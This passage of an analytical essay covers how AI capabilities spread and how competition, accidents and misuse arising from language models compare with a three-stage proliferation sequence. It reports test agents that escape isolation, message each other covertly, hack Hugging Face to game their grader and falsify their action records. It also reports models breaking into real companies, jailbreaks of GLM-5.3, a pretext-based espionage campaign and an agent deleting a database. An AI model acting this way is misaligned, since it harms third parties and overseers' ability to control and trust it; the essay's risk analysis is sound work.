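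Five cases picked for their fame cannot show how often any of these patterns occurs. Deborah Avant, another reviewer in the roundtable, asked why the book concentrated on dynamite and the AK-47. In her reply, published with the reviews by Law and colleagues, Cronin says she chose them because she wanted to explain two technologies with an unusually large effect on political violence. She also looked at explosives that did not catch on in the same way, such as guncotton and gelignite. That comparison helps explain why dynamite spread, but it does not show what share of dangerous technologies end up as weapons for individuals.

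A list of famous terrorist weapons overstates that share because it leaves out technologies that terrorists didn't make famous. Britain and Germany competed to build battleships from 1897 to 1914, but private groups never adopted battleships as weapons. Marconi's radio spread as openly as dynamite, and armies used it heavily, but no wave of terrorism is named after it.

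## How fast do AI capabilities spread beyond the leading laboratories?

Training an advanced AI model takes a large investment in computing power, so a handful of companies usually reach a new ability first. Others can reach it later, when training a similar model has become cheaper, or much sooner if a company that has such a model sells access to it, publishes it or loses control of it.

### Falling training costs

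Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe what happens as training gets cheaper. They relate an AI system's performance *p* to the money *i* that its developer spends on compute:

*p* = *f*(*i*)

The function *f* measures how efficiently money turns into performance. It rises over time because newer chips do more operations per dollar and better training methods need fewer operations to reach the same performance. Performance is something a developer can measure directly, such as how well a system predicts the next word of a text. A capability is something the system can do in the world, such as solving programming problems, and it may appear abruptly once performance is high enough.

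When *f* rises, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same spending also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect.

They illustrate both effects with three actors and a "Capability X" that requires a certain level of performance. A large investor spends heavily to advance the frontier, a secondary actor such as an ordinary company spends moderately, and an individual or small research group spends little. At first nobody can reach X. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches it first, then the company, and finally the individual. By then the large investor is well beyond X and may have found other capabilities nobody else has. The three actors roughly match the three stages of diffusion, although the first holder is a company rather than a state.

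According to the paper, the number of operations AI chips perform per dollar doubled about every two years, and between 2012 and 2022 better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed accuracy in image recognition about every nine months. Together, these rates would halve the cost of a given performance roughly every six and a half months. Actual costs fell at close to that rate in two cases. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, and in 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, for a tenth of the price.

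At this pace, a capability that first cost $100 million, the upper end of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, would cost $1 million after about three and a half years and $10,000 after a little over seven. By then, a leading laboratory that still spent $100 million would get training that would have cost $1 trillion at the start.

Pilz and colleagues make three simplifying assumptions, then relax each one. The first is that everyone's spending stays constant, but AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest companies, which widened their lead. The second is that everyone benefits equally from better methods, but leading companies have become secretive. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design in 2019 and almost none of GPT-4's in 2023. The third is that people can use only the models they train themselves, but today they can also use models trained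 by others.

The leaders' advantage can also disappear if performance reaches a ceiling. Software has recognized handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so more spending now adds little. Some dangerous capabilities may also never be expensive. The protein-structure program AlphaFold took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, from the same year. Many institutions could build a specialized biological model of that size from the start, without a period in which only a few powerful actors had one.

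### Routes to a capability

Once people can use models that others have trained, the cost of training no longer determines who has a capability. The main ways to get access differ in what the new user gets and how much control the original developer keeps.

| Route | What the newcomer gets | What the original developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper training | A model of its own | Only its own unpublished methods |
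| Published weights | A copy to run and alter | Almost nothing after release |
| Paid access | Use of a model on someone else's computers | Price, safeguards, monitoring and who may use it |
| Theft | A copy, without permission | Security beforehand, and little afterwards |
| Copying from outputs | A model that imitates a stronger one | Who may buy answers, and how many |

Weights are the parameters a model learns in training. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and usually sells access over the internet.

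Paid access lets individuals use a capability without possessing it. A subscriber can use a new model on the day it goes on sale, while a rival company may need months to build one as good. This can reverse the order of the stages, with individuals using the capability before most institutions can produce it. But the developer can refuse requests, look for signs of misuse and close accounts. If these safeguards work, individuals can use the model for ordinary programming, while only the developer and its chosen partners can use it to write attack software. The same model is then at two stages of diffusion, and anyone who gets round the safeguards brings the attack capability to the individual stage without having to train or steal a model.

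How far a stolen model spreads depends on who steals it. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. A government might keep the model secret, which would leave the capability at the first stage, while a group like the Shadow Brokers might publish it for everyone.

A developer that pays for access to a stronger model can use distillation to build a model of its own with similar abilities. It collects a large number of the stronger model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Outsiders can rarely see what a company trained on, so it is hard to know how much of its catching up comes from distillation and how much from its own research.

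### The lag of open-weight models

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The research institute Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests of ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's separate index for hacking and computer security. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a general index from the company Artificial Analysis. Two government bodies run their own tests. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

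| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | The best at each date since January 2023 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best at each date since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
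| AISI, 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

All of these lags are under eight months, far shorter than the years an individual would wait for training costs to fall. They are shorter because companies with large budgets train models and publish the weights for free, so people with small budgets don't have to train their own.

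The measured lag depends on the method. It grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Epoch AI allows for this by averaging the lag over every day in its period. It counts an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed model is significantly better. Requiring the open model to score strictly higher raises the average for 2026 from four months to six.

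The choice of test can matter even more. On Raschka's index, Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, was only 71 days behind at its release because it had caught up with a competitor much newer than GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an essay based on a benchmark called WeirdML, found that the same model was the first open model to match GPT-4, more than a year after GPT-4's release.

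Epoch AI gives two reasons to think the true gap is larger than its estimate. Leading companies do not always release their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. In CAISI's assessment, for example, GLM-5.2 scored well below Claude Opus 4.6 on an unpublished CAISI software test, although GLM-5.2's developer placed its coding ability between those of the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

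It is unclear whether the gap is closing. Epoch AI found that the average lag grew from three months to four. AISI found that the lag in cyber capabilities shrank from between six and ten months for most of 2025 to between four and seven, but Barry's later figure is at the top of that range. The leaders still have a lead, as the performance effect predicts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes an AISI test in which two new OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended.

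### The price of use

People who download a finished model pay only to run it. AISI compared the cost of running two pairs of similarly able models on tasks that both models in the pair always solved. In the first pair, the cost per task fell 60 per cent in about four months, from $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6 to $6.12 with GLM-5.2. In the second, it fell 98 per cent in about five months, from $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 to $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

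These two figures are too far apart to give a reliable rate. They use advertised prices, which partly reflect what each company chooses to charge, and they leave out every task that the cheaper model sometimes failed. A low price is also little use to an attacker if the model stops partway through the attack. On a longer test, a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older.

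Prices are also falling at the frontier. On the network that both Astra models took over, the median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Deliberate delay

In 2026, leading companies held back some models because of their capabilities. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish on its own. It gave access only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix software flaws before attackers had a similar model. They found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

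The head start lasted about five months, by Anthropic's account. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could now build complete attacks too. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with the model's developer, but others also found the model dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes a test in which GLM-5.3 used public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model also succeeded at multistage attacks in tests by the company Irregular.

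OpenAI has also restricted models, offering GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers in November. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian account of reporting by WIRED, describes how the evaluation company Vals tested models on simulated company networks. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI also restricts, met about 81 per cent of the objectives, and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download met 73 per cent. The gap was wider in the harder of the two scenarios, where OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. Each attempt cost $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model and $2 or $3 with DeepSeek's.

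The value of a delay of this length depends on how defenders use it. Mediafax also summarises a study of 13 large American firms that received Mythos Preview. They disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than expected from a comparison with 267 Chinese technology firms. The gain was only about 40 per cent when the comparison was with 26 large firms outside China. Anthropic had chosen the 13 firms, so the gain may partly reflect other differences between them and the comparison firms. Even when a flaw is found, some users may not install the fix, as happened with WannaCry.

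### Fixed-capability and frontier targets

Delay works differently depending on what a policy tries to control. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A frontier target is whichever systems are most advanced at a given time, whatever they can do. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the American power grid.

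The most advanced systems keep getting more expensive to train, so a government can monitor them by watching a few very large computing clusters. But the cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling. Restrictions on chip exports might limit how many countries can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips that a frontier model needs, but Toner thinks they are useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips together in a basement.

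She makes the point with a thought experiment about nuclear weapons. Suppose technical advances kept reducing how much uranium a small bomb needed and how highly enriched it had to be. At first, governments could track large quantities of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year. Real bombs have not changed in this way, and fissile material is still the bottleneck.

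Toner writes that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year. On either estimate, a restriction on a given capability can provide time to adapt, which Toner calls an adaptation buffer, but it is unlikely to hold indefinitely.

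The average lag behind the frontier is a poor guide to how soon open models will gain any one capability. AISI compared open models with closed ones released up to February 2026, and warned that its results did not predict when open models would match the much larger jumps of that April. A capability that appears abruptly in a closed model may take open developers longer than usual to reproduce, or less time if they discover how it was done.

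### Months and decades

Only nine states have nuclear weapons after eight decades, while open-weight AI models match earlier closed ones within months. These figures are not directly comparable, because the nuclear figure counts states with complete weapons, whereas a model may be only part of what an attacker needs. The difference therefore doesn't establish that AI is moving quickly through stages of spread that nuclear weapons never reached.

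The Nth Country Experiment suggested that nuclear design knowledge spread much faster than the weapons did. An AI model may be able to carry out most steps of a cyberattack itself, so the lag in months behind the leading laboratories is a reasonable guide to when attackers could have the capability. In biology, a model can give instructions, but someone still has to do the laboratory work, so a lag measured on software tests is little help in predicting when an amateur could do it.

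How quickly AI capabilities spread also depends on whether a few companies keep publishing their models' weights. If they all stopped, people with small budgets would have to rely on paid access, theft or falling training costs, and could wait years rather than months for a model they fully controlled. But stopping would affect only future models, because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded in the same way that South Africa could dismantle its nuclear bombs.

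## Have AI harms come in the order the sequence predicts?

The Uber crash of 2018 was an AI accident, so if "the technology" means AI in general, accidents began at an ordinary company years before most people had heard of language models. The general-purpose models behind today's chatbots and agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision) are a fairer test of the three-stage sequence. Since the start of 2025, developers, police and outside investigators have documented competition, accidents and misuse involving these models.

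### Competition between companies and countries

Companies developed these models, but governments were soon competing over them. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and in July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI strategy called "Winning the Race". The state rivalry that the sequence puts first had therefore begun before most of the harms described below.

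Recent attempts to slow down give some idea of the pressure on AI companies. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the cost and the research delay significant. Anthropic supports slowing the development of the most advanced models if companies coordinate and can verify one another's compliance. In a September essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a more cautious pace, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

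Anthropic's position suggests that it expects to lose ground if it slows down alone, because otherwise it would not need its rivals to join in. Such competitive pressure is a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. The evidence is indirect, though, and a coordinated slowdown can also suit a company for commercial reasons. OpenAI did pause without waiting for anyone else, so competition seems to have made caution harder but not impossible. A pause by a company in San Francisco also does not bind Chinese developers such as the maker of GLM-5.3.

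### Tests that reached real companies

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, on computers it had tried to isolate from the internet. The models got around the isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained some private data and took control of a server. An unreleased research model did most of this.

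OpenAI invited METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to exploit was not exploitable. They set out to fool the program that scored the test, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. The attack gained them nothing, because they had already worked out the answers and were wrong to believe that the program would check how they had got them.

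In late May, one team at OpenAI had already seen an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the managers who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI also has software that monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

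OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside company, was connected to the internet by mistake.

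- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognized that the company was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.
- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, concluded that the company was real and had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

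A further search turned up a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

### Does "accident" fit?

By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition, these were accidents. Nobody at either company intended the break-ins, and more careful engineers could have prevented them. Anthropic at first took roughly this view, calling its three cases "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models. (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.)

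Anthropic changed its mind after a closer look, and in its later assessment it also blames the models' recklessness and their tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited what the model could see. When given stronger hints that the internet was real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it barely changed what it did and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

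At OpenAI, many agents joined the attack after noting in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Some refused to take part. Others looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated. The older accidents, such as the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, involved no comparable behaviour by the technology itself.

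The number of attempts affects how much protection a barrier gives. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past it, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but if 1,200 agents each try independently, there is about a 70 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. This calculation assumes independent attempts, whereas OpenAI's agents shared what they found, so a single success could help hundreds of others.

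*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the risk assessments used for reactors and aircraft assume that engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. But Anthropic had never tested its models on the kind of exercise Mythos 5 met, which gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits.

"Accident" is therefore accurate about the people involved but misleading about how the harm happened. "Misuse" is worse, because no person wanted the harm. Google DeepMind's term "misalignment" fits the Hugging Face attack well, because many of the agents knew they were going beyond what OpenAI intended. It fits the Opus 4.7 case less well, because that model mistook the real company for part of the exercise.

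Loss of control is the broader term for cases in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developers set and they fail to stop it in time. The agents did not need goals of their own for this to happen. OpenAI had given them the goal of passing a test, but nobody had authorized the way they pursued it. Anthropic likewise found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task. More extreme versions, in which a system resists its developers over a long period for its own purposes, remain hypothetical.

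### Deliberate misuse

Individuals were misusing these models well before the break-ins of 2026. On 1 January 2025 an American soldier shot himself in a vehicle that then exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel, injuring several people. Police said he had used ChatGPT in his planning, and OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given him only information that was already public. If that is right, he might have found the same information with a search engine, so the case is weak evidence that AI added to the risk.

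A better example is in Anthropic's threat report of August 2025. One criminal had used the company's coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organizations and threaten to publish it, which Anthropic thought would once have taken a team. This is close to the last stage of the sequence, in which an individual has the means of a larger group. However, the model ran on Anthropic's computers, so the company could detect the criminal and close his accounts.

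Other cases are harder to attribute. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites a campaign that the Federal Bureau of Investigation has recorded since April 2025. Attackers used AI-generated voices to impersonate senior American officials and tried to get access to accounts, sensitive information or money. The report does not identify the attackers, who could be individuals, gangs or a foreign government.

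The best-known case of misuse involved a state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes activity that the company detected in mid-September 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a group sponsored by the Chinese state tried to get into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. By posing as a security firm doing defensive tests, the group reportedly got Claude to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation independently. These figures and the attribution to China are Anthropic's own.

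The campaign was misuse, because the group acted deliberately. It was also part of a rivalry between states, so it belongs to the first stage of the sequence as much as to the last. The same was true of Japan's biological attacks on China, but this state-backed group used an American company's product and did not need a weapons programme.

In biology, the best evidence on whether AI gives beginners a dangerous ability is a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues. They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks modelled on the stages of making a virus. Some participants could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. The whole series of tasks, the trial's primary endpoint, was completed by 5.2 per cent of the AI group and 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group.

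The groups were about equal in size, so those percentages correspond to four people and five. Numbers this small cannot rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The researchers therefore pooled the results for individual tasks after the trial, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Plausible values ranged from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

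That uncertainty grows when an attack is modeled as a chain of steps. If the same multiplier applied independently to each of three steps, 1.4 would become about 2.7 for the whole chain, while the low estimate would become 0.4 and the high one 18. The trial found no such gain in people who finished the whole series, but it was too small to rule one out.

The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It does not cover later models, and those of late 2026 are far more capable. It also does not measure how much AI would help someone who already has laboratory training, as Bruce Ivins did.

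### Together rather than in turn

Another accident came in July 2025, when an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause changes, according to the World Internet Conference's report.

| Date | Event | Who was using the model | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Explosion in Las Vegas | An individual | Misuse |
| From April 2025 | Impersonation of American officials | Unidentified attackers | Misuse |
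| July 2025 | Deletion of a company's database | A customer | Accident |
| Reported August 2025 | Extortion of at least 17 organizations | One criminal | Misuse |
| September 2025 | Espionage against about 30 organizations | A state-sponsored group | Misuse, arising from rivalry |
| January 2026 | Claude's first known break-in during a test | The developer | Accident, with misalignment |
| July 2026 | The attack on Hugging Face | The developer | Accident, with misalignment |

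The three kinds of risk overlapped. Competition continued throughout the period, and the most serious accidents came after individuals had begun to misuse the models, which reverses the second and third stages of the sequence. The developers themselves had these accidents, before the most capable models had spread.

The role of companies explains much of this. With nuclear weapons, it was at least possible to distinguish the states that held the bomb from the institutions that did research and from the public. A leading AI company is one of a few powerful actors in a race, a research laboratory that can have accidents, and a business that earns its income by selling access to millions of people, some of whom will misuse it. All three dangers can therefore begin within months of each other at a single company, and governments can also become customers, legitimate or otherwise. Dynamite also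 came from a private business and reached violent individuals early, but Nobel was not competing with a foreign power when he sold it.

The predicted order may still hold for catastrophic harms. No AI system has caused devastation on the scale Bostrom describes, so two years of smaller harms cannot show the order in which such disasters would come.

### Loss of control and the number of holders

The argument that a technology becomes more dangerous as it spreads depends on the number of people or organizations that have it, but a single holder can lose control of it. At the time of the Hugging Face attack, the model that carried out most of it was available only inside OpenAI, so the capability had barely spread. The attack was possible because the agents could find previously unknown flaws, persist for days and cooperate. Less capable agents would probably have stayed inside the environment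 they were running in.

The number of developers can be a misleading measure of risk. If, hypothetically, 100 developers each had a model with a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of causing a serious loss of control, the chance of at least one such event would be about 10 per cent a year. A single developer whose more advanced model had a 20 per cent chance would pose about twice that risk. Amodei reasoned similarly in September, when he wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, behaving as OpenAI's did, might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He heads a competing company, and IBTimes UK does not report any calculation behind his forecast.

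Factors other than capability also affect whether a model causes harm. Anthropic's models broke in with basic methods, such as trying weak passwords, because someone had left internet access open. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT. A developer can therefore make a more capable model safer, although 30 per cent is still high and models may not behave the same way in the real world as in a simulation.

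Wider access matters again once other developers have models of similar ability. OpenAI expects many models, including open-weight ones, to reach that level soon. Each new holder can run a model with weaker safeguards than its developer used, and the World Internet Conference's report warns that as models spread, risks seen only in controlled tests may appear in ordinary use. The danger begins with the first holder and can grow as more holders are added. If a loss of control ended civilization, the later stages of the sequence would not happen.

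### What the records miss

Counts of AI incidents are a poor guide to how often harm occurs. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collects media reports of AI incidents and hazards. The World Internet Conference's report gives the OECD totals as about 2,700 for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025 and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026, or roughly 225, 380 and 575 a month. The report cautions that such growth does not measure growth in actual harm, because press coverage and collection methods also change. The report also excludes military uses of AI, where much of the competition between states would appear.

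Accidents at AI companies become public mainly when the companies look for them and disclose them. The two victims that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic also missed the fourth case in its first search, and later widened the search to about 481 million records. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents, many of them presumably trivial.

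On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the complaint alleges the company told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times but had publicly reported only 27 cases. No court has tested the allegation, and the figure of 80 counts alleged losses of control, not successful attacks. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI denies neglecting safety and says every large developer faces such risks.

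Even independent investigators depend on the companies they investigate. OpenAI set the dates METR could examine, which excluded the agents' earlier behaviour in training and their later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges it was aware of the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting outside investigators.

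The measured rate of harm can depend heavily on what investigators look for. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004 per cent. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. Anthropic and the institute used different tests and counted different things, so neither figure is a general accident rate.

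These gaps could distort the apparent order of events. A developer keeps records of its tests and its customers' activity, so it can find accidents and misuse if it looks. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no such record, and intelligence agencies do not publish their operations. Both individuals and states may therefore misuse AI more often than is publicly known.

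People can also blame AI for harms it did not cause. In November 2026, after disruptions at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase, the American homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. The aviation disruption was linked to a router installation, JPMorgan Chase reported a software bug, and Microsoft blamed a shortage of network capacity.

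## Do existing AI risk taxonomies already track who holds a capability?

The best-known AI risk taxonomies do not record how many people and organizations have a capability at a given date. Some taxonomies classify harms by who or what causes them, and some by when they happen. In 2025 a group working for the Chinese state and a lone criminal both used Claude to attack organizations. Most taxonomies would put both attacks in the same category, although the difference between the attackers matters for the three-stage sequence. AI developers' safety policies come closer to tracking who has a capability, because they sometimes specify whom a model might help.

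### The MIT AI Risk Repository

A team based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) keeps a public database of AI risks that other writers have proposed. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) explains how the team took 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents and classified them by cause, using three variables.

| Variable | Possible values | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|
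| Entity | An AI system's action; a human's action; an interaction or unclear | 42%; 38%; 21% |
| Intent | An expected result of pursuing a goal; an unexpected result; not specified | 35%; 35%; about 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment; after deployment; both or not specified | 13%; 62%; 25% |

The team could classify 1,480 of the risks (86 per cent) this way. Of the others, 136 lacked enough information and 87 did not fit the team's definition of a risk. One document, for example, listed "Governance - Regulation" without explaining how regulation was a danger. The percentages describe what authors have written about, not how often each kind of harm occurs.

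"Timing" here refers to the life of a single AI system, not to the spread of a capability. A deliberate attack using the restricted Claude Mythos Preview would get the same three labels as one using the freely available GLM-5.3: human, intentional and post-deployment. The labels don't show how many more people could attack with GLM-5.3. The 2025 attacks by the state-sponsored group and the criminal would also get these labels, because "human" covers both governments and individuals.

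The timing variable is more useful for identifying harms that happen inside a laboratory. An unreleased model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, so that harm came before deployment. Slattery and colleagues warn that too much attention to deployed systems may lead people to overlook threats from development itself, and the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic partly support that warning. Intent is harder to classify in the Hugging Face case because the agents expected to break in but OpenAI did not expect them to, so the label depends on whose goal is used to classify the harm.

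Slattery and colleagues also classify risks by type of harm, in seven domains with 24 subdomains. One subdomain covers competition between AI developers or "state-like actors", and another covers cyberattacks and weapons. An arms race and a terrorist attack would therefore have separate entries, but the list is static and does not indicate which danger is larger now. The team acknowledges that it could not capture how likely or severe each risk is, so the database cannot be used to test whether the relative weights of the dangers shift over time.

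The team keeps adding to its list of risks. Its original search, in April 2024, led to 43 documents, and experts' suggestions had added 31 more by December 2025. These updates add new risks but don't relabel existing ones when more people gain the capability. This is still more than most taxonomies offer, since the team found that few describe how they will be revised.

### Sources, accountability and stages

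The World Internet Conference describes the three risk categories in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as based mainly on source and impact. The misuse category implies an actor with bad intentions but doesn't distinguish a government from an individual. A later edition could add new evidence about either one and still classify the risk as misuse.

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside proposed four sources of catastrophic AI risk. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (Arda, 2024) lists them as malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AI. Organizational risks come from human error and the complexity of the systems people work with, and rogue AI means systems that people cannot control. The list covers all three dangers in the three-stage sequence and adds loss of control. But the four sources have no order or dates, and all four can be present at once.

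Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, also in 2023, sorted harms to whole societies with a decision tree based on accountability. By Arda's account, the tree covers harms whether or not a single group is accountable for them. Its outcomes include effects that were bigger or worse than the creators expected, side effects they knowingly accepted, and deliberate use as a weapon by criminals or by states. Critch and Russell therefore separate the two attackers of 2025. However, a harm's place in the tree would stay the same if ten thousand more criminals got the tool. Diffusion might still move some harms to a different branch, because it is easier to hold one developer responsible for a model than everyone who has altered a published copy.

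A scheme from early 2024, which Arda attributes to Clare, does put risks in order. It links misalignment to a model's training, misuse to its deployment and systemic risks to its "social diffusion", with competition making all of them more likely. This is almost the reverse of the three-stage sequence, which puts a structural danger first. The two don't necessarily conflict, because Clare follows a model from the laboratory into society, while the three-stage sequence follows a capability from one class of holder to the next. Arda objects that risks do not arrive in such a neat order, and the events of 2025 and 2026 support this objection, since competition, accidents and misuse overlapped.

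Other taxonomies treat the spread of AI as a danger in its own right. In 2018, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, included proliferation among the strategic risks of military AI. A later taxonomy for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research lists it beside miscalculation and escalation. The World Internet Conference puts the proliferation of dangerous capabilities in its category of catastrophic and existential risks. These taxonomies treat proliferation as a separate hazard instead of recording how far each hazard has spread.

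Researchers at the University of Edinburgh who classified the risks of image-generating models distinguished anticipated risks from observed ones. This is one label in the literature that must be updated after the first real case, but it shows only that the harm has happened, not who can now cause it.

### Novices and state programmes

Leading AI companies classify their models by capability and require safeguards at each level. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels. A model with "High" capability could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could create "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm" and needs safeguards during development as well.

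OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines the High level in biology and chemistry partly by the kind of person a model could help. A model reaches this level if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "'novice' actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background)" that enables them to make known threats, according to the policy text quoted in the LessWrong forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

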